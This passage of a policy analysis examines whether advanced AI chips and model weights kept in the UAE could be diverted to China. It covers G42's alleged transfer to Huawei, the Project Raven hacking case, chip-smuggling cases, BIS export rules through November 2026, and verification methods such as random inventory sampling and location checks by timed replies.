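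The alleged transfer took place before G42 promised to give up Chinese suppliers and before it gave Microsoft its assurances, so it would not have broken either promise. If the allegation is true, a company under the national security adviser was willing to share militarily useful technology with Huawei while also working with American partners.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) that the report should slow American AI exports to the Gulf. The Biden administration had taken a different approach, welcoming Microsoft's investment in G42 in 2024 even though its agencies may have had this information in 2022. If they did, officials may have doubted the intelligence, or believed it and thought American investment was the best way to pull G42 away from China. The public evidence doesn't show which.

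### Hacking for the Emirati government

The evidence about the UAE's cyber operations is much firmer, because it comes from an American criminal case. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, who had all worked for American intelligence or the US military, became senior managers at a UAE company that carried out hacking operations (HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M*). The company was DarkMatter, and the men belonged to a secret unit called Project Raven, which helped the UAE spy on its enemies (Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*).

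Their tools included "zero-click" attacks, which can take over a device without its owner doing anything. A US State Department document on one of the three, hosted by the American digital rights group EFF (2023), links the hacking systems to the UAE's intelligence gathering. At least one system was a controlled defense article under US military export rules, and the man had no license to provide services connected with it.

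In September 2021 the three men signed the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, accepting the filing of two criminal charges. Prosecutors drop the charges under such an agreement if the defendants meet its conditions, so it is not a conviction. The men agreed to cooperate with investigators, accept limits on their future work and pay $1,685,000. ITPro's *DoJ fines former intel operatives who provided hacker-for-hire services to UAE* reports that Baier's share was $750,000, Adams's $600,000 and Gericke's $335,000. A senior Justice Department official said the company's systems let others take data, without authorization, from computers around the world, including in the United States.

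In this case the controlled expertise went to the UAE, and the settlement contains no allegation that the UAE passed it on to China or anyone else. The case matters for AI because the UAE was willing to pay for access to other people's computers. If a foreign company keeps data in Abu Dhabi, the state could pressure an employee, demand access from the operator or send someone into the building, rather than attack from abroad. Many governments spy and have similar powers, and the settlement does not show that the UAE ever took a foreign customer's data from a data center on its territory.

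Gallagher tried to connect this history to G42, describing DarkMatter as its corporate affiliate and writing that Xiao, G42's chief executive, had held leadership positions at Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary. If that is correct, Xiao came from the same group of companies as the hacking unit, but it does not follow that he took part in Project Raven or that G42 inherited its tools.

### Does the UAE now have too much to lose?

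Defenders of the partnership can reply that a state building an AI industry behaves differently from a trader who can lose one company and register another. G42 is planning a five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi, including a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. The company expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026, and Xiao hopes to sell AI services abroad (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*). To carry out these plans, G42 will need new American chips for years and customers who trust it with their data.

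The UAE has responded to this kind of pressure before. It gave up uranium enrichment and accepted wider inspections when it wanted foreign reactors, and G42 turned away from Chinese suppliers when it needed American technology. Washington still has some leverage after easing the rules in July 2026, because G42 must become an American company within nine months to keep its new access to chips (Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud company Core42, argues that the UAE's improved export status will itself strengthen AI security (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His argument depends on the company's commercial interest in that status, which also gives him a reason to make it.

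The best reason for doubt is Sudan, where the UAE already had a great deal to lose, including its reputation and its supply of Western weapons. If the UN mission and Human Rights Watch are right, that risk did not stop people in the UAE, some of them officials, from supporting the RSF. After years of such allegations, the UAE has not lost much so far. The United States gave it better access to AI chips in July 2026, and Britain was still licensing military exports to it in October. Emirati leaders could reasonably conclude that their partners would forgive a serious breach if the relationship was valuable enough.

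Sending American chips or software to China would probably be riskier, since China is Washington's main rival and the RSF is not. The UAE also has less reason to take that risk, because it can sell computing power without handing over the machines. But these incentives affect only what the state chooses to do. An employee bribed by a foreign intelligence service might pass on technology even if doing so endangered the UAE's five-gigawatt campus.

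Cutting off chip supplies to the UAE would also hurt American companies. Microsoft owns part of G42, and other American firms expect to sell it hardware, so they would have reason to lobby for a mild response. Most importantly, the threat of a cutoff deters the UAE only if it expects a breach to be discovered. American agencies reportedly learned of the Huawei transfer in 2022, but the public heard about it only three years later, when unnamed sources spoke to a newspaper.

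## Have AI chips been diverted through the UAE, and what rules apply now?

No public conviction, guilty plea or official finding appears to show that anyone has diverted AI chips through the UAE. These chips are powerful processors used to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. Smugglers have moved them to China despite American export controls, but prosecutors have described routes through other countries.

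The suspicion that AI chips have been diverted through the UAE rests on general statements. News reports in early 2025 listed the country with Singapore and Malaysia as a place smugglers used. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes the lawyer David Rybicki describing a "typical pattern" of exports to "Turkey, UAE, or the Maldives" and then on to Russia or China. He was talking about controlled technology in general and cited no case. His description fits the cheap circuits that Dubai companies sent to Russia at least as well as it fits AI servers. The allegation that G42 helped Huawei is about software, so it isn't evidence of chip diversion either.

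### Where smugglers have sent the chips

The table shows six cases from 2025 and 2026, all of them accusations. The details come from Gerut, the Justice Department, Fortune (2025), Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China* and China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

| Accused | Goods | Alleged route or false buyer | Outcome of the alleged scheme |
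|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects in Singapore, 2025 | Dell and Super Micro servers | Singapore, then Malaysia | Final destination unclear |
| People behind ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Nvidia products, including a $28.4 million invoice | A customer in Singapore | Goods apparently went to other users |
| Four US residents, November 2025 | Nvidia chips and supercomputers | Thailand and Malaysia | 400 chips reached China; investigators stopped two other shipments |
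| A Super Micro cofounder and two others, March 2026 | Servers, in a $2.5 billion scheme | Taiwan, then a company in Southeast Asia | Servers went to China; the cofounder pleaded not guilty |
| Three Americans or US-based traders, March 2026 | 1,250 servers, in two orders | Invented buyers in Thailand | Both orders failed |
| Nine people in Taiwan, August 2026 | 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips | Sale from Taiwan to Chinese customers | Prosecutors call an Nvidia manager the "central figure" |

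A Houston company and its owner have also pleaded guilty to smuggling AI technology out of the United States, in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, according to the Justice Department. More recently, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million that allegedly went to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

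The methods resemble those of Mayrow General Trading. In the Florida case, prosecutors allege the defendants used a fake realty company in Tampa as a front. In the Thai case, the partners allegedly invented end users and prepared papers to satisfy suppliers' compliance staff. One partner told another to delete every mention of China from a sales pitch. The first order was for 750 servers at $170 million, or about $227,000 each, far more than the value of the radar parts that went to Pakistan through the UAE in 2001.

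Suppliers and inspectors caught some of these cases. A supplier's own controls stopped the $170 million order. American export control officers found that ALX Solutions' supposed customer was not at its Singapore address, but the goods had apparently already gone elsewhere. The accused in the Super Micro case include the general manager of the manufacturer's Taiwan office, and a supplier's checks are much less effective if its own managers are helping the smuggler.

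### Why the UAE is missing from these cases

Licensing probably explains part of it. From 2023, exporters needed a license to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, but usually not to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. A smuggler could therefore avoid American license review by naming a Thai customer instead of a Dubai trader. GAO found a similar pattern years earlier, when nearly all the failed post-shipment checks in transshipment centers involved goods exported without a license.

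Rybicki says most investigations take years, so anything under investigation now may not lead to charges for several more years. G42's campus is also too new for anyone to expect a court record about its chips yet.

Chinese companies could also use chips legally without bringing them into China, by renting computing power from foreign data centers over the internet. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power this way was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Any such use of chips in the UAE would not appear in a list of smuggling cases.

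The lack of UAE cases is therefore weak evidence that Emirati traders behaved well or customs officers were alert, and better evidence that smugglers preferred places where they needed no license. The UAE's long history of diversion of other goods doesn't prove that AI chips leaked either, because a few large, expensive shipments to known data centers differ from pallets of microcontrollers.

### From licenses to a partnership

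The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement to many other countries, including those in Group D:4, the BIS list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The UAE and its Gulf neighbors were in that group.

The Biden administration then tried to make large foreign data centers easier to supply while keeping control over them. From October 2024, a data center in an eligible country could apply for advance approval, which would let exporters supply it without a separate license for each order. To be approved, the center had to meet strict requirements, and BIS promised high standards of physical security and cybersecurity, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

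In January 2025 the administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes a worldwide license requirement for the strongest chips and new controls on the weights of closed AI models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and developers of closed models do not publish them. Pre-approved data centers would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026.

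The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. That month, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI and semiconductors. Exporters still needed licenses to ship chips to the UAE because BIS continued to enforce the license requirement for countries in Country Group D:4.

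BIS later cited this framework as a basis for license-free chip sales. Its July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, presents those sales as consistent with the May 2025 agreement but does not list the UAE's promises for keeping the chips secure.

### Who can buy chips without a license?

The rule took effect on July 10, 2026. It removed the UAE from D:4 and from D:3, a group for chemical and biological weapons concerns. It also added the UAE to A:5, whose members get the most favorable treatment on license exceptions.

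That move alone would have ended enforcement of chip licensing for the whole country, because BIS was not enforcing the requirement for A:5 countries. BIS therefore announced that it would still require licenses for the strongest chips there, and it added the UAE by name to the license requirement for a less powerful tier. Only buyers on a new approved-entity list, Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the export rules, are exempt from both requirements.

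The list also determines who may use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets exporters send certain military items, commercial satellites and sensitive dual-use goods to trusted recipients.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other sensitive goods under STA | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Yes | None |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | No license | No | April 6, 2027 |
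| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No license | Yes | None |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | License needed; BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | Not on the list |
| Other companies | License needed | No | Not on the list |

Press coverage described the rule as making military goods, satellites and AI hardware license-free for the UAE. That description is accurate for how G42, Core42 and the other approved buyers can get chips. For an ordinary company in Dubai, however, Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) is right to object that the rule widens access to license exceptions instead of removing license requirements. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, also thinks some private companies may gain little in the near term.

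The approval covers government agencies but not state-owned corporations, contractors or grantees, so it excludes Edge Group, the state company whose armored vehicles turned up in Sudan. It does cover the armed forces, although mortar rounds that Bulgaria had sold to them apparently reached Darfur without Bulgaria's permission.

Approval automatically covers the subsidiaries of American companies, but BIS did not extend G42's approval to every company that G42 owns. G42's entry names one subsidiary, and Core42 has its own entry. This matters because the congressional letter of January 2024 raised concerns about 13 of G42's subsidiaries and affiliates as well as the parent.

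### New applicants and the April deadline

Any other company in the UAE can apply to join the list by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. The Defense Department, which normally helps review export licenses, has no named role.

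For STA applicants, BIS will weigh American security and foreign policy interests, including the company's record and ability to comply. The rule sets no separate criteria for chips and does not require an inspector to visit the applicant first. Thirty days may be enough to review a well-known American cloud company, but would leave little time to investigate the owners and customers of a new Emirati one.

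G42 and Core42 have until April 6, 2027, to become American companies. If they don't, they will have to apply for approval like anyone else. BIS does not define what would make them American, so it is unclear whether registering a new parent company in the United States would be enough or whether the ownership would have to change. The distinction matters because the UAE's national security adviser holds a position at G42.

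BIS's explanation ties the deadline to the companies becoming American, but the list itself ends both approvals on April 6 unless BIS issues a further notice. On a strict reading, the companies would need that notice even if they had become American. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives the deadline as April 10, but the published rule gives April 6 in both places.

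The expiry would stop new license-free deliveries, but the rule would not require G42 to return chips it had already received. BIS would therefore have much more influence over a company that still needed chips than over one that had finished building.

### What approved buyers still cannot do

Part 744 of the export rules still applies after approval. It restricts particular uses and users, and includes the Entity List. Core42 can receive chips for its own data center without a license, but it cannot use its approval to supply a company on the Entity List or to support a prohibited weapons program.

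The rules would also restrict reselling chips within the UAE. Suppose Core42 bought 10,000 chips and sold 500 to a trading company in Deira. Since the trading company is not on the list, Core42 would need a license for that sale, even if the chips never left the country. An exporter would need a license for the original export if it knew the trading company would be one of the end users.

The exemption requires the ultimate consignee and all end users to be on the list. But customers who rent computing power in Abu Dhabi never receive the chips, and BIS had long treated such remote use as something other than an export. The July rule does not require approved companies to screen these customers, although other agreements may. By contrast, a January 2026 Federal Register rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China requires the recipient to screen customers and prevent unauthorized remote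 access.

### Inspections, reports and addresses

The July rule contains no new inspection scheme. BIS says it has an export control officer in the UAE and works with the authorities there, and it can still request end-use checks as usual. But an approved company does not have to accept a fixed number of visits, let BIS count its chips or meet a stated security standard to stay on the list. Under the 2024 program for foreign data centers, such standards were supposed to be settled before BIS approved anyone.

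The rule also does not add a requirement to report regularly on where the chips are after delivery. Exporters still have to file ordinary export declarations, but these cannot show whether the buyer later moved the servers.

STA requires more paperwork than license-free export. The exporter must meet the exception's conditions, keep records and report each shipment in the government's export system as fully as a licensed one. Under STA's standing conditions, the recipient must also give the exporter a signed statement before shipment. These conditions do not apply to license-free chips, because their exporters are not using a license exception. An American cloud company in Abu Dhabi could therefore face more paperwork importing thermal cameras for data center security than importing the data center's chips.

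Delivery addresses are another weak point. BIS marked the address fields for G42 and Core42 "reserved," so suppliers have no address to check an order against. BIS says in a note that listed companies may receive goods under STA at any of their UAE addresses, even though the accompanying table doesn't approve either company for STA. The exemption for chips is tied to the companies, not to specific addresses.

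BIS says that purchasers and intermediate consignees in STA transactions do not need approval either. The same appears to be true under the chip exemption, which names only the ultimate consignee and end users. If so, a Dubai freight forwarder could handle servers for Core42 without being on the list.

An unlisted purchaser could still place an order and falsely name G42 as the recipient, much as the broker in the Mayrow case allegedly named a customer in Egypt. A supplier could expose the lie by calling G42 on a number it had found independently. The short list makes this check much easier, since it has two known Emirati companies rather than hundreds of obscure wholesalers.

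### Why did Washington ease the rules?

BIS gave both security and economic reasons. It described the UAE as a regional leader in operating a strategic trade control system and cited its commitment to protecting sensitive technology, its decades of cooperation against Iran, its designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the war with Iran. BIS also called the UAE the United States' largest trading partner in the Middle East and put Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion.

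The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the new chip access as a reward for the UAE's military help. The timing makes this plausible, and BIS's own explanation partly supports it. But while military help and investment explain why Washington wanted to favor the UAE, they are poor evidence that a server will stay where its buyer said it would.

BIS praises the UAE's trade control system but offers no figures on permits, seizures, convictions or failed end-use checks to support that praise. It acknowledges the risk of diversion, saying that it works with the UAE to prevent illicit buyers from exploiting the country's new status and its well-connected ports and airports.

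Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its possible security risks. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) highlights a single sentence promising MGX favorable reviews. MGX had used USD1, a digital currency issued by a business linked to President Trump's family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX. The connection justifies questions from Congress, but it does not prove that the investment influenced the rule.

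The Foundation for Defense of Democracies had wanted slower AI exports to the Gulf. The rule only partly addresses that concern, by making G42's approval temporary. BIS issued the rule without inviting public comment, as the law allowed, so companies and researchers had no formal chance to ask for inspections or reports before it took effect.

### What changed in November 2026?

As of August 26, G42's entry in the regulations still had the July terms, according to CustomsMobile, a customs reference site. The biggest change was a November 19 rule that restricted data centers serving Chinese companies.

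An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, based on the speed Nvidia publishes. Linked data centers count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting one customer's work among them.

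Approval under the July rule does not override part 744, which contains this requirement. If Core42 wanted new chips to serve a large Chinese customer, its supplier would need a license even though Core42 is on the list. The requirement also applies if the chips' use changes after delivery. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or risk restrictions on future exports.

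The rule narrows the biggest gap in the July terms, but it depends on the operator knowing who the customer is. A Chinese company could rent computing power through a subsidiary in Dubai, and the operator would have to identify the parent company. This license requirement does not apply below the threshold.

BIS also introduced license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Three of these countries appear in the smuggling cases above. Qualifying American companies in the five countries are exempt, but exporters have to report shipments to them, which the July rule did not require for American companies in the UAE. Smugglers may now look for new routes, so the UAE's absence from the earlier cases is even less reliable as a sign that chips won't be diverted through it in the future.

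The same rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the older chip licensing system based on the D groups. The UAE is no longer in those groups, so BIS would need separate wording to keep requiring licenses for the strongest chips there. BIS seems unlikely to let every trader in Dubai buy those chips without a license while it tightens sales to Malaysia, and its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces no such change.

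That announcement also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS officials will still have to interpret and enforce it. They are taking public comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise the threshold.

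The US now sets detailed conditions on chips in the UAE, but the repeal also removed the separate export control category for AI model weights. BIS had not enforced the Diffusion Rule since May 2025, so this changed the written law more than everyday practice.

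## What does the record predict for chips and model weights kept in the UAE?

Most of the goods that traders diverted through Dubai were small, cheap and hard to tell apart. Once a microcontroller left a shop in Deira, nobody could pick it out from thousands of others. An AI server in a data center near Abu Dhabi is heavy and expensive and has its own serial number, so the history of the trade is a poor guide to how hard it would be to notice a missing server. That history is more useful for predicting how servers might go missing, because a false buyer or a bribed manager can divert any kind of goods. Model weights differ from both kinds of hardware because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

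The quantities are also new. In May 2025 the United States was considering letting the UAE buy more than a million of Nvidia's leading chips, according to Fortune (2025). The researcher Lennart Heim, quoted by the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that the planned five-gigawatt campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. A loss of 0.1% of that number would be 2,500 chips.

### How AI servers differ from earlier goods

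| Feature | Goods in earlier cases | AI servers in a large data center | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Often small enough for a suitcase | Racks that need a truck, though the chips inside are small | Easier to notice if a whole rack goes |
| Value | $16,000 for a set of radar parts | About $227,000 per server in one alleged scheme | More reason to steal, and more reason to keep count |
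| Identity | Parts often sold by the thousand | Serial numbers, and a secret key inside each advanced chip | Easier to trace |
| Buyers | 875 UAE names on a Commerce Department watch list in 2011 | Government agencies, two Emirati companies and eight American ones exempt from licensing | Easier to check |
| Location | Resold, sometimes within weeks | Meant to stay in one building for years | Easier to visit |
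| Operator | A trader with no use for the goods | A company that earns money by running them | A loss costs the operator money, but the operator could also hide one |
| Visibility in use | Hidden inside other equipment | Powered and connected to a network | Easier to monitor until someone unplugs the server |

The operator is probably the most important difference. Mayrow General Trading made money only by passing goods on, whereas a cloud company makes money by keeping its servers busy, and its engineers would soon notice one that stopped responding. A thief would need their help or silence, which would be hard to get for hundreds of machines at a site run by Microsoft. Under the plan reported in 2025, 80% of the chips would go to American companies and 20% to G42, according to ChinaTalk.

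The smaller buyers look more like the old transshipment trade. A Dubai company that isn't on the approved-entity list still needs a license for advanced chips, and it has the same reasons to lie about its customers as the wholesalers in Deira had. The sellers may also be hard to track. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a chip trade with only a few major distributors but many small resellers around the world.

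As servers age, they also become more like the goods diverted earlier. Some of the centrifuges that Khan's network sold to Iran may have been machines that Pakistan had retired. Data centers retire equipment too, and an operator has much less reason to watch 10,000 old chips that it no longer needs. Export rules still restrict their resale, but by then the chips may be on pallets in a warehouse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that officials verify the disposal of any AI chip that its owner declares broken or obsolete, so that nobody can quietly resell it.

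### Can an auditor just count the racks?

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, helped lead the team that negotiated the 2025 chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In May 2025 he responded to critics who feared the chips would reach China. "Modern AI supercomputers are 8 feet tall and weigh two tons," he said, unlike "diamonds smuggled in a briefcase." He said that "an auditor can just visit the data center and count server racks" to check on them.

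He repeated the argument the next month at a conference in Washington, saying of the racks that "they don't walk out doors" (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). But in Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, he called diversion "certainly a concern that we have to take seriously" and pointed to "extensive security requirements" in the deals. He also expected the Gulf states to "honour our security agreement" (The National, 2025).

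Sacks is right about the theft of whole racks. Thieves emptying a hall would need trucks, lifting equipment and inside help, and any visitor would notice the missing racks. The smuggling cases described earlier mostly involved complete servers, which suggests that buyers want working machines rather than loose chips.

But a count of racks doesn't show what is inside them. One of Nvidia's large racks, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 processors, according to AI Engineer. An auditor who only counted racks would not notice ten missing chips, which would be worth about $300,000 at the price of roughly $30,000 that ChinaTalk gives for the H100, an older chip.

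ChinaTalk put Sacks's claim to o3, an OpenAI model. The output included the objection that someone could swap the contents of a rack just before or after an audit. It also included a guess that 5% to 50% of the chips in a G42 data center would leak if rack counts were the main safeguard. No data supports that range, so it deserves little weight. The objection about swapped contents is much better supported, because American prosecutors have since described a scheme that used dummy servers.

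### Servers that never reach the data center

Investigations have found that chip smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. An auditor in Abu Dhabi can't count servers that went missing on the way there. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a third country. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

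AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. These routes did not depend on removing servers from a large, well-known data center.

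If G42 paid for 1,000 servers and received 900, it would presumably complain. The danger is greater when G42's own staff sign for goods that didn't arrive, or when a trader falsely names G42 as the recipient of an order it never placed. In the case of a false order, an auditor could visit G42 and find every server it had bought without detecting the diversion.

A better check would match the serial numbers of the chips that the manufacturer shipped with those of the chips that came online in Abu Dhabi by a certain date. The American think tank CNAS (2025) suggested that BIS require notice whenever someone exports or re-exports a controlled AI chip or transfers its ownership. These notices would help investigators trace chips, although a smuggler could still falsify them.

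### Whose list does the inspector use?

Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors need a record of which chips should be in a building to confirm that the right ones are there. BIS has license applications and export declarations, but these record what companies shipped over time, not what is in the building today. A separate American program for approved foreign data centers requires inventory logs and reports twice a year, but the July 2026 rule places no such duty on buyers on the UAE list.

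An inspector without independent records has to ask the operator for a list of servers, and checking that list will not reveal missing servers that the operator has left off it.

Inspectors may also be shown fakes. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers replaced servers they had already shipped to China with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to verify their guides' identities, look for tampered labels and check that the equipment works. The best test is to switch on a chip and authenticate it using its secret key.

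Even these tests require access to the site, and the few American officers in the UAE cannot force an operator to let them in. A visit arranged well in advance also gives a dishonest operator time to borrow servers from another site.

The IAEA failed to find Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the 1980s partly because it relied heavily on inspecting sites that Iraq had declared. It later began using a much broader range of information about each state. A similar approach to chips would involve checking shipping records, company ownership and informants' reports as well as the data halls that G42 shows to visitors.

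### What a random sample can find

Suppose 200 of a campus's 20,000 servers, or 1%, are missing. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines. That is 1.5% of the servers, so each missing server has a 98.5% chance of not being picked. The chance that none of the 200 is picked is about 0.985^200, or 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing server.

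With only 20 missing, the chance falls to about 26%. The table uses $227,000 per server, the price in the alleged Thai scheme.

| Missing servers | Share of 20,000 | Value | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | $45 million | 95% | About 300 |
| 20 | 0.1% | $4.5 million | 26% | About 2,800 |
| 2 | 0.01% | $450,000 | 3% | About 15,500 |

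Random sampling therefore usually exposes large losses but often misses small ones. If 20 servers stayed missing all year, the inspector could raise the chance of picking at least one of them to about 70% by drawing a new sample of 300 each quarter.

These figures rest on three assumptions:

- The sample is truly random. If the operator chooses which hall to open, the chance of finding a missing server may fall to zero.
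- The list of serial numbers comes from an independent source, such as the manufacturer's shipping records.
- The inspector can authenticate the hardware. If a sticker is enough, a replica will pass.

A missing server also doesn't prove diversion, because it may be in a repair shop. At one American supercomputing center with 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. If each of the 20,000 servers held eight chips, that rate would mean about 720 replacements a year. A dishonest technician could declare some good chips broken and sell them, and the paperwork would look like ordinary maintenance.

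Avellar and Grunewald suggest another kind of random check, in which BIS asks the owner to send in particular chips within 24 to 48 hours. In the UAE the owner could take them to the American embassy in Abu Dhabi or the consulate in Dubai. Someone who had sold a chip to a buyer in Shenzhen would struggle to get it back in time.

Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in inspections as highly effective. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports that a team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thinks these inspections fall short on security. Avellar and Grunewald mention that an owner could put the requested serial number on a different chip, so their high rating makes sense only if the staff receiving the chips can test them properly.

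### A barred customer can use chips without moving them

A Chinese company could use the servers over the internet while every one of them stayed in place. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a server in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether an American firm was using it for ordinary cloud services or a middleman linked to China was using it to train models.

The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China already gets around the chip controls through remote access to chips in the cloud. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes remote access as the easiest route for users who can't buy the chips. ChinaTalk considers it a far more likely problem in the Gulf than the removal of hardware.

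The history of front companies suggests how chips in the UAE could be misused. A firm in a Dubai free zone could rent computing power in its own name for a hidden customer, just as Mayrow's managers allegedly bought microcontrollers for customers in Iran. Nothing would have to be shipped onward, so there would be no second bill of lading. The cloud company would see a customer that had a trading license and paid its bills.

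The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies covers part of this problem, but it applies only above about 760 H100 chips. That threshold equals 95 of the 20,000 servers in the example above, or less than half a percent. A Chinese customer could openly use fewer chips than that, or hide its ownership and use more.

Auditors can also check remote use through the operator's billing records and logs. They can calculate how much computing each customer has received by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, running time and the share of their capacity in use. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a customer could split its work among several cloud companies, so the companies would probably have to share information. G42 is developing a system to make computing use more transparent for Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, but an outside auditor would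 still need access to the underlying records.

### Location checks in late 2026

Instead of sending an inspector, the United States could have the chips report their own location. The leading method works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends a random message to the chip over the internet.
2. The chip signs the message with its secret key, which proves which chip is responding.
3. The server measures how long the reply took to come back.

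Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives five milliseconds after a request comes from at most about 500 kilometers away. A five-millisecond reply to a server in Abu Dhabi would rule out China, because even Kashgar, in China's far west, is roughly 2,600 kilometers away. Ruling out Iran is harder because Bandar Abbas is only about 240 kilometers from Dubai, and a chip in Bandar Abbas could reply to a server in Dubai in less than three milliseconds.

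A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because the connection may be bad. Smugglers could also use very fast private lines to make a chip look closer than it is, or take control of the trusted server. The method works only after the chip is installed and connected, so it can't track a shipment from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi. But if BIS knew which chips should have come online, any that hadn't would be a useful warning.

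The CSET researchers compared five kinds of checks and concluded that only physical inspections and these timed replies were reliable enough. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. They recommend using timed replies widely and adding physical inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is very little compared with the value of the chips.

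The UAE would be a relatively easy place to use the method, because the chips will be concentrated at a few known sites. An American-controlled server near each site could check the chips several times a day. This would work well against moving the chips to China but would do nothing about a Chinese customer renting them in Abu Dhabi.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced software called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The software is optional, so a smuggler would presumably leave it off.

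Congress is considering making location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). In November it was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's annual defense bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

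The committee's version would not necessarily bring timed replies to the UAE. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods and gives it up to a year to require one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a post by a blogger with no legal training, points out that one option is "periodic" audits, which need not be random. The sampling example supports her concern, because a schedule known in advance would undermine the example's first assumption.

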